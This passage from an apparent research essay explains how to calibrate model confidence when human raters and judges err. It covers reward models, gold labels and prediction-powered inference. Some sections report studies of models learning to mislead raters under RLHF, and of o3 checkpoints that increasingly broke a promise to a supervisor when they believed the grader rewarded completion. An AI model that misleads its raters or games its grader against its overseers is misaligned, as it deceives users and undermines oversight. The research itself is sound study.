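Raters could not read a 5,000-token passage carefully in the three minutes they had, and their verdicts were wrong about four times in ten even before the model's RLHF training. A more damaging objection is that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Since the model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, sounding persuasive was nearly the only way to earn more reward.

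Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model with room for the whole passage and a reward model that was also given the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, so the cut passages can't fully explain the original result.

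The original researchers replied in the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, saying that many companies without the computing power of the leading laboratories also cut long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That fairly describes some raters, but the original paper had presented the setup as ordinary practice.

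The critique does not overturn the human verdicts. Raters did accept far more of the trained model's wrong answers, which shows that a can change by 24 points when the answers come from a different source. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how much a changes in competent training, where a model can often get more reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions were cut in about a third of cases. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Presumably this incentive matters most on questions too hard for the model to answer and for the rater to check.

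*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more evidence of the same tendency. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements that leave a false impression.

### Correcting with an outdated rate

Here is what such a change would do to a correction. The figures are an illustration, with a taken from the first row of the table above and the rest assumed. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, before and after training, and that raters accept 80% of the correct ones throughout. At first they accept 41% of the wrong ones, so they accept 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 60.5% of all answers. The correction gives

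(0.605 − 0.41)/(0.80 − 0.41) = 0.50,

which is right. After training, a is 0.65 and raters accept 72.5% of the answers. A developer who still uses the old rate gets

(0.725 − 0.41)/(0.80 − 0.41) = 0.81.

The estimate is further from the truth than the raw acceptance rate, because dividing by 0.39 turns the 12-point rise in approval into a 31-point rise in estimated accuracy. Similarly, if the developer trains confidence on the new verdicts and converts it with the old rates, an answer that is certainly wrong gets a confidence of (0.65 − 0.41)/0.39, or 0.62.

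Measuring a again would fix the bias, since (0.725 − 0.65)/0.15 = 0.50. But the gap between b and a has shrunk from 0.39 to 0.15, so matching the precision of an estimate from true labels now takes about 35 verdicts per true label instead of about 6.

### What a reward model predicts

In many training programs, raters never say whether an answer is correct. They see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The standard *Bradley-Terry model* gives each answer a score r and assumes that

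Pr(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the logarithmic penalty on the raters' choices, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes is logistic regression on differences in reward. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data, a flexible enough reward model learns the probability that raters will prefer one answer to the other, whatever their reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may prefer an answer because it is longer, or because it sounds confident even when it is wrong.

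Suppose raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one by odds of 3 to 1 when both have the same tone, and a confident answer to a hesitant one by 4 to 1 when both are equally correct. In a Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so a confident wrong answer beats a hesitant right one by 4 to 3, or 57% of the time. A language model trained on a reward fitted to these preferences would gain more by dropping its hesitation than by correcting a mistake.

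A single reward score isn't a probability. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, and the added number can differ between questions. So the comparisons give no reason to think that an answer scoring 8 on one question is more likely to be correct than an answer scoring 3 on another. Confidence scores must be comparable across questions in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a further calibration step that turns rewards into probabilities. If that step uses raters' verdicts, though, those probabilities are again calibrated to judgments.

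### Confidence after training on human feedback

Training on human feedback seems to make models overconfident. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models that have only learned to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions one proposed explanation, "preference collapse", in which a model trained to give the answer people prefer stops giving weight to alternatives that might be correct and concentrates its probability on one answer.

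But human judgment is not the only possible cause of overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning also worsens overconfidence when a program checks the answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised training on example answers brought the expected calibration error to 0.034, while reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. Training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers gave a pattern similar to reinforcement learning.

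Most of this training has no term that rewards accurate confidence, so poor calibration is unsurprising even with perfect labels. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned its raters' mistakes. Overconfidence concentrated on the wrong answers that raters accept would be better evidence.

### Does longer training make a model follow its grader?

A model that produces whatever its grader rewards will change its behavior if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards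 finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

Both copies then got a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
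| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern. To check whether later versions were just more responsive to anyone's wishes, Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs about harmless matters of programming style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

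The graders in the documents were automatic, and the experiment didn't measure a or b. But it does provide evidence that a model can come to follow its beliefs about the grader more closely during training, as the human simulator from the previous section would. If such a model learns what its raters overlook, they should overlook a growing share of its remaining mistakes, and a value of a measured early in training will be too low.

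### When error rates carry over to a new model

Developers often measure a judge's error rates once and then use them to correct the scores of many systems. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out when this is legitimate for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Let a₀ and b₀ be the rates measured on the original sample, a₁ and b₁ the judge's rates on the new agent, and μ the agent's true success rate. The corrected estimate is then too high by

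(μ(b₁ − b₀) + (1 − μ)(a₁ − a₀))/(b₀ − a₀).

In the illustration above, this is 0.5 × 0.24/0.39 = 0.31. The old rates give the right answer only if the numerator is zero, because either both rates are unchanged or the two changes cancel. A developer comparing two agents will rank them in the wrong order if the difference in bias favors the worse agent by more than the true gap between them.

The paper assumes that the judge is equally accurate for every agent after accounting for whether the agent succeeded and for recorded features of its work, such as length. In an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that tends to make longer attempts would therefore look less successful than it is.

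One remedy is to measure a and b separately for each kind of attempt. This needs hand-checked successes and failures of every kind that the new agent produces. With 48 kinds and 600 checked attempts, only 21% of a simulated agent's work fell into kinds with at least five examples of each outcome. With 4,800 it was still only 80%. What a developer can report therefore depends on the evidence available:

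| Evidence | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Checked successes and failures of every kind, and a judge that can tell them apart | A corrected estimate, using separate rates for each kind |
| Some kinds not covered | A range |
| Human labels for a random sample of the new agent's work | An estimate based on the sample, with its margin of error |
| Several judges, with a limit on their shared errors known from outside evidence | A range that allows for shared errors |
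| Several judges, with no such limit | The estimate that assumes independence, how it changes with shared errors, and no ranking |

For the second row, suppose 20% of the attempts are of kinds nobody has checked, and successes among the rest make up 44.5% of all attempts. The success rate must then lie between 44.5%, if every unchecked attempt failed, and 64.5%, if they all succeeded. These numbers come from an example in which the true rate was 52.5%. Applying the rater error rates for short attempts to the long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

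Because each agent's score has a range and a margin of error, the developer ranks one agent above another only if its whole interval lies higher. Otherwise, the developer reports the range of places each agent could occupy. In a simulation with four agents, correcting all their scores with one pair of error rates got the order wrong in all 250 attempts and misjudged one agent by 24.5 points on average. Using a random sample of human labels kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent.

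These results come mainly from simulations and treat the human labels as the truth. The assumption about recorded features is also hard to defend for a model trained on approval. If training makes wrong answers more persuasive without changing their length or topics, separate error rates for each length and topic will be as outdated as a single pair of rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would reveal such a change even if its cause were unknown.

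## What further evidence can tie confidence to the truth?

To measure a rater's error rates on a model's own answers, a developer has to know which of those answers are correct. This requires *gold labels*, which are treated as the truth because a much more reliable method produced them. For example, a gold label might come from a specialist who spends a day on an answer that a crowd worker would judge in three minutes.

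### Checking a random sample

Suppose the usual rater has judged 10,000 of a model's answers and accepted 69% of them. The rater has also judged another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same model, and experts then determine which of those 200 are correct.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 120 | 14 | 134 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

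The developer estimates b as 120/134 = 0.90 and a as 12/66 = 0.18. The estimate of a is less certain, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, because it uses only 66 wrong answers. If the model were right 95% of the time, 200 gold labels would include only about ten wrong answers, and the standard error would be about 13 points. Estimating how often raters miss a model's mistakes therefore takes more gold labels when the model is more accurate.

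The sample also gives the accuracy directly, as 134/200 = 67%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to improve such an estimate with the cheap verdicts. The rater accepted 66% of the sample but 69% of the other answers, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. The method raises the estimate accordingly:

estimate = 0.67 + λ(0.69 − 0.66).

With λ = 1, the result is 0.70: the rater accepted 69% of the 10,000 answers, and the method adds one point because the rater's acceptance rate on the sample was one point too low. The rater's acceptance rates on the sample and on the 10,000 answers have the same expected value, so the second term is zero on average. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, this makes the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the rater is biased.

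The best λ depends on how informative the verdicts are. When there are many verdicts, it is the covariance of the verdict and the truth divided by the variance of the verdict. For the usual rater, this is 0.69 when 70% of the answers are correct. If the verdicts carry no information, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the gold labels. *PPI++* (2023) estimates λ from the data, so that poor verdicts don't make the result worse than the gold labels alone. In this example, the standard error is 3.2 points with the gold labels alone, 2.6 with λ = 1 and 2.4 with the best λ.

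*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of gold labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the cheap label and the truth. For the usual rater, the squared correlation is 0.48, so the developer needs about half as many gold labels.

Testing calibration requires a separate estimate of accuracy at each level of confidence. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 gold labels, so ten levels would take well over a thousand. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide gold labels among confidence levels. Its simulations used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 80.5% were right. With 200 gold labels, the typical error in estimated overall accuracy was 4.6 points if every level got the same number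 of labels and 2.5 points if each got labels in proportion to the number of answers in it. A simple random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points. But proportional allocation leaves few labels for rarely used levels, so a developer who wants to test calibration there has to accept a less precise estimate of overall accuracy.

Gold labels can distinguish World 1 from World 2, which even unlimited votes could not do. In World 2, 5,000 of the 6,000 answers that look correct are right. If experts checked 30 of them at random, they would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one error. The raters' votes would not reduce the number of gold labels needed here, because raters accept right and wrong answers in this group equally often, so their votes have zero correlation with correctness.

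### How many gold labels can a judge save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much of the expert's work a language model judge can take over. If the judge's verdicts match the truth no more often than the evaluated model's answers are right, the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth is at most one half. No unbiased method can then reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

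For example, a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. The judge is as accurate as the model and catches every mistake, but only half of its rejections are justified, so someone still has to check which ones are. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.47, so each gold label used with the judge is worth about 1.9 gold labels used without it.

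High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts a random 90% of its answers. The judge agrees with the truth on 82% of all the answers and has no average bias, but its verdicts don't help identify which answers are right.

Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. The saving stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem also applies to crowd workers, but it does not rule out larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

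Choi and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result with a different method, which estimates a and b from gold labels and then applies the correction formula (q − a)/(b − a). They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The method needed fewer gold labels than checking a random sample directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many gold labels as checking a random sample directly.

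By the same calculation, the correction formula with the usual rater would need about 6% more gold labels than direct checking, while prediction-powered inference with the same rater needs about half as many as direct checking. Prediction-powered inference needs fewer because it also uses the share of correct answers in the sample, while the correction formula uses the gold labels only to learn a and b.

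### Sharing error rates between models

The correction formula's one advantage is that a developer can measure a and b once and reuse them for every new model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs gold labels for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the two methods coincide if the gold labels come from a different model. To keep the estimate unbiased, λ must then be 1/(b − a), which for the usual rater is 1.43 instead of 0.69. The same factor multiplies any difference in how the judge treats the two models.

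As the previous section showed, error rates shift between models, and Fiedler measures the consequences on MMLU-Pro. Two judges marked answers by two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | Truth | Raw verdicts | Shared rates | Separate rates | Prediction-powered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
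| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, the estimates using shared rates put the worse model ahead by more than 20 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Their error was 2.2 times that of the raw verdicts with Mistral Large as judge, and 1.6 times with Gemma 4 31B. Mistral Large's gap b − a was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large as judge the interval ran from −63 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the difference about threefold.

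Fiedler recommends reporting the gap for each model, and the difference between the gaps, before trusting a correction. In biology, this check would have given clear warning. In mathematics, the difference between the gaps was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared rates still put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. Passing the check is therefore not enough when two models are nearly tied.

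### When the gold labels are human too

All of this assumes that the experts are always right, but the audits of Humanity's Last Exam, whose answers were written by experts, give reason to doubt that. Choi and colleagues work out what happens if the reference labels contain errors.

Experts' mistakes can make the usual rater look less accurate than it is. Suppose the rater and a panel of experts judge the same 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct. The experts accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and their mistakes are independent of the rater's within each group. They accept 695 answers, of which 665 are correct and 30 are incorrect. The rater accepts 604.5 of these on average, so the developer estimates b, the rater's acceptance rate for correct answers, as 0.87 instead of 0.90. The rater also accepts an average of 85.5 of the 305 answers the experts reject, so the developer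 estimates a, the rate for incorrect answers, as 0.28 instead of 0.20.

If the developer uses these rates to correct the rater's 69% acceptance rate, the result is (0.69 − 0.28)/(0.87 − 0.28) = 69.5%, which is the share that the experts accept. Correcting a rater's verdicts with gold labels therefore calibrates them to the judgments of whoever produced those labels.

The true rates are recoverable if the developer knows how often the experts err. Let μ be the share of answers that are correct. The share of answers that both the rater and the experts accept, and the share that only the rater accepts, are

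0.6045 = 0.95 · bμ + 0.10 · a(1 − μ),
0.0855 = 0.05 · bμ + 0.90 · a(1 − μ).

Solving the two equations gives bμ = 0.63 and a(1 − μ) = 0.06. The experts' acceptance rate gives μ = (0.695 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.70, so b is 0.9 and a is 0.2, which are the correct values.

This calculation assumes that the experts' and the rater's judgments are conditionally independent, which fails if the same answers mislead both. In World 2, suppose the experts judge every correct answer and every obvious error rightly but accept half of the plausible errors. The developer would then estimate a at 0.28, when it is 0.34, so the rater now looks better than it is. Correcting for the experts' average error rates leaves a at 0.28 and moves b from the right value, 0.90, to 0.96. Among the 6,000 answers that look correct, the experts accept 92%, although only 83% are right.

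A reference that shares a judge's bias can also make the bias seem to improve accuracy. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removes a judge's preference for long answers and measures how well its rankings then match the reference. The match improved on a dataset with careful human labels. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt and tended to put longer ones higher, the share of the top two answers that the judge identified fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Longer answers may really be better there, or GPT-4 may have the same bias as the judge, and we can't tell which from GPT-4's rankings.

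The experts' own error rates must also be estimated. A second panel with more time could check the first, but then its error rates would need estimating too, unless the checking ends in something other than an opinion.

### Outcomes settled without raters

Some questions have answers that can be checked without human judgment. An election result shows whether a forecast was right, running a program shows whether it produces the right output, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. A model trained on such outcomes with a proper scoring rule learns the probability of the outcome, rather than the probability that a person would judge the answer correct.

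These labels also have weaknesses. A wrong program can pass its tests, and a proof checker verifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the original question. Forecasts take time to resolve, and someone has to write questions with unambiguous outcomes. The main limitation is that many answers people want checked, such as legal arguments or interpretations of historical sources, are never settled by tests, proofs or later events.

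Developers would therefore like to train confidence on questions with known outcomes and use it on questions without them. Good evidence shows that it carries over from one kind of settled question to another. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model on resolved real-world events, and its gains persisted on 293 independently written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on forecasts also improved calibration outside forecasting, on SimpleQA's short factual questions and on two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. In *CALIBER* (2026), confidence trained on mathematics became better calibrated on GPQA and on trivia questions, though calibration away from the training data remained imperfect.

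Simple adjustments after training seem to be less robust. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) fitted several standard adjustments to forecasting questions and tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. They made the ECE worse, even though both sets consisted of forecasts. The paper's own method, which trains a small model to do the adjusting, still worked well. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrates models' predictions of scientific results separately for each field. It warns that this needs representative past results from the same field, which don't exist for a new kind of experiment.

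Every test in these studies has an answer key or a recorded outcome, so none of them measures calibration on questions that only people can judge. Calibration may not carry over to those questions, since answer quality didn't in one study. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared a model trained on checkable mathematics with one trained on a reward model for chat. The two scored almost the same on a mathematics test, 79.8% and 79.2%, but on open-ended requests they scored 62.8 and 77.0, after an adjustment for length and formatting. Ability on checkable tasks carried over to other checkable tasks but didn't determine the quality of open-ended answers. Confidence may behave differently from answer quality, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which measured overconfidence only on programming tasks, also cautions that the pattern may change where success is ambiguous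 or subjective.

Both the ranking of answers and the probability attached to each would have to carry over to the new field. The ranking could carry over because a model might recognize shaky reasoning equally well in mathematics and in history. But as with probes, the same score may correspond to a different accuracy in the new field. A developer could test both on questions that only people can judge today but that events or proofs will settle later. Even then, the questions that get settled may be easier than the ones that never do.

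### Asking raters to predict other raters

Raters sometimes know more than their votes show. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who know this usually also know that most people don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge about other people. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

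Their model compares this question with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Each person receives a private clue and votes accordingly. Everyone knows how likely a yes vote is if the right answer is yes, and how likely it is if the right answer is no, but they don't know which answer is right. The numbers below are invented so that votes and confidence are the same for both questions.

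| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of yes before any clue | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes expected if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes expected if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
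| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A yes voter on Philadelphia is 67% confident, so predicts 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86% yes votes. All predictions lie between the two possible vote shares, so the actual share is always above them if yes is correct and below them if no is correct. Votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those could get both right.

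The guarantee depends on the crowd being large and on people understanding how votes would differ in the two cases. The crowd also needs good enough evidence, because the rule selects the answer that best fits what its members collectively know. If nobody knows about Harrisburg, the rule can't find it. The rule would also fail in World 2 as described, where raters accept plausible errors exactly as often as correct answers, so the predicted and actual votes would both be 90%. But if raters accepted 97% of the correct answers and 85% of the plausible errors, and knew this, their predictions for a plausible error would fall between these figures. The actual acceptance rate of 85% would then be lower than predicted, which would identify the answer as an error even though a large majority accepted it.

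Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, where it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most people predicted a nearly even split and so gave the rule little information beyond the votes themselves. Dermatologists also judged skin lesions, and art professionals judged the prices of artworks. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because everyone knew that expensive works are rare and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

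Results for future events are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) reported three preregistered studies in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Events predicted | Participants | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
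| 110 election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

No difference in the table is larger than seven events. Among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of races right, compared with 77.3% for the majority. The rule seems to need a minority that really is better informed, and such a minority is less likely to exist for a football game that hasn't been played than for a question about a state capital.

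To judge a model's answer this way, each rater has to give one extra number, a prediction of the share of other raters who will accept it. With more options, each person has to predict the share for every option, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out. The rule returns a verdict rather than a probability, so a model trained on it would still need estimates of how often the verdict is wrong. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (2020), Martinie, Wilkening and Howe instead combine people's probabilities, using their predictions of what others will forecast to identify the experts. On 500 yes-or-no problems, this method outperformed the others they tried.

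### Helping raters judge better

A developer can also try to reduce the raters' errors. Raters who have more time may notice their own mistakes, as the annotators of sentence pairs did when they reread their labels and withdrew some of them. Tools can take over steps that people do badly. In a critique, a second model points out possible flaws, and in a debate, two models argue opposite sides before the rater decides. In both cases, the hope is that a rater can confirm a flaw, such as a gap in a proof, more easily than find it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys similar methods for automatic raters, which carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict.

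Selecting better raters makes labels modestly more accurate. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote among users of an app classified 78.2% of skin images correctly, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Choosing the users who had done best on training images, and giving their votes more weight, added another 3 to 4 percentage points. The gain was only 1 to 2 points when each category counted equally, so part of it probably came from the more common diagnoses.

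Tools can change how sure people are without making them more accurate. *LeanSide* (2026) let students read proofs in ordinary language while Lean checked a formal translation of each step. When the system marked a proof as verified that some students had doubted, their confidence didn't rise until they had checked that the translated steps meant what they had intended, and then it rose substantially. The translation is the right part for people to check, because Lean can catch a logical gap that every reader misses but can't check whether the translation is faithful. However, the students' ratings of their own confidence can't show whether they accepted fewer wrong proofs.

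Even a measured rise in accuracy wouldn't show that shared errors had become rarer. Suppose one kind of assistance helps World 2's raters catch obvious errors and another helps them catch plausible ones, while b stays at 0.9.

| Assistance | Obvious errors accepted | Plausible errors accepted | a | Correlation between votes on wrong answers | Correct among answers that three raters accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
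| None | 20% | 90% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 82.7% |
| Catches obvious errors | 5% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 83.3% |
| Catches plausible errors | 20% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 98.4% |

Both kinds lower a by the same amount, so the raters' average accuracy improves equally. With the first kind, the raters share nearly all the remaining mistakes, and a unanimous verdict is hardly more reliable than before. Something like this may have happened to the nine language models in Kohli's study, whose errors became more correlated when they reasoned step by step. Critiques and debates could have either effect. If the critic misses the same gap as the raters, or argues persuasively for a mistake, giving every rater the same critique will make their errors more alike.

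To find out which effect the assistance has, a developer can have experts check a random sample of the answers that every assisted rater accepted. The developer can then compare the error rate with that of a similar sample that raters judged without help.
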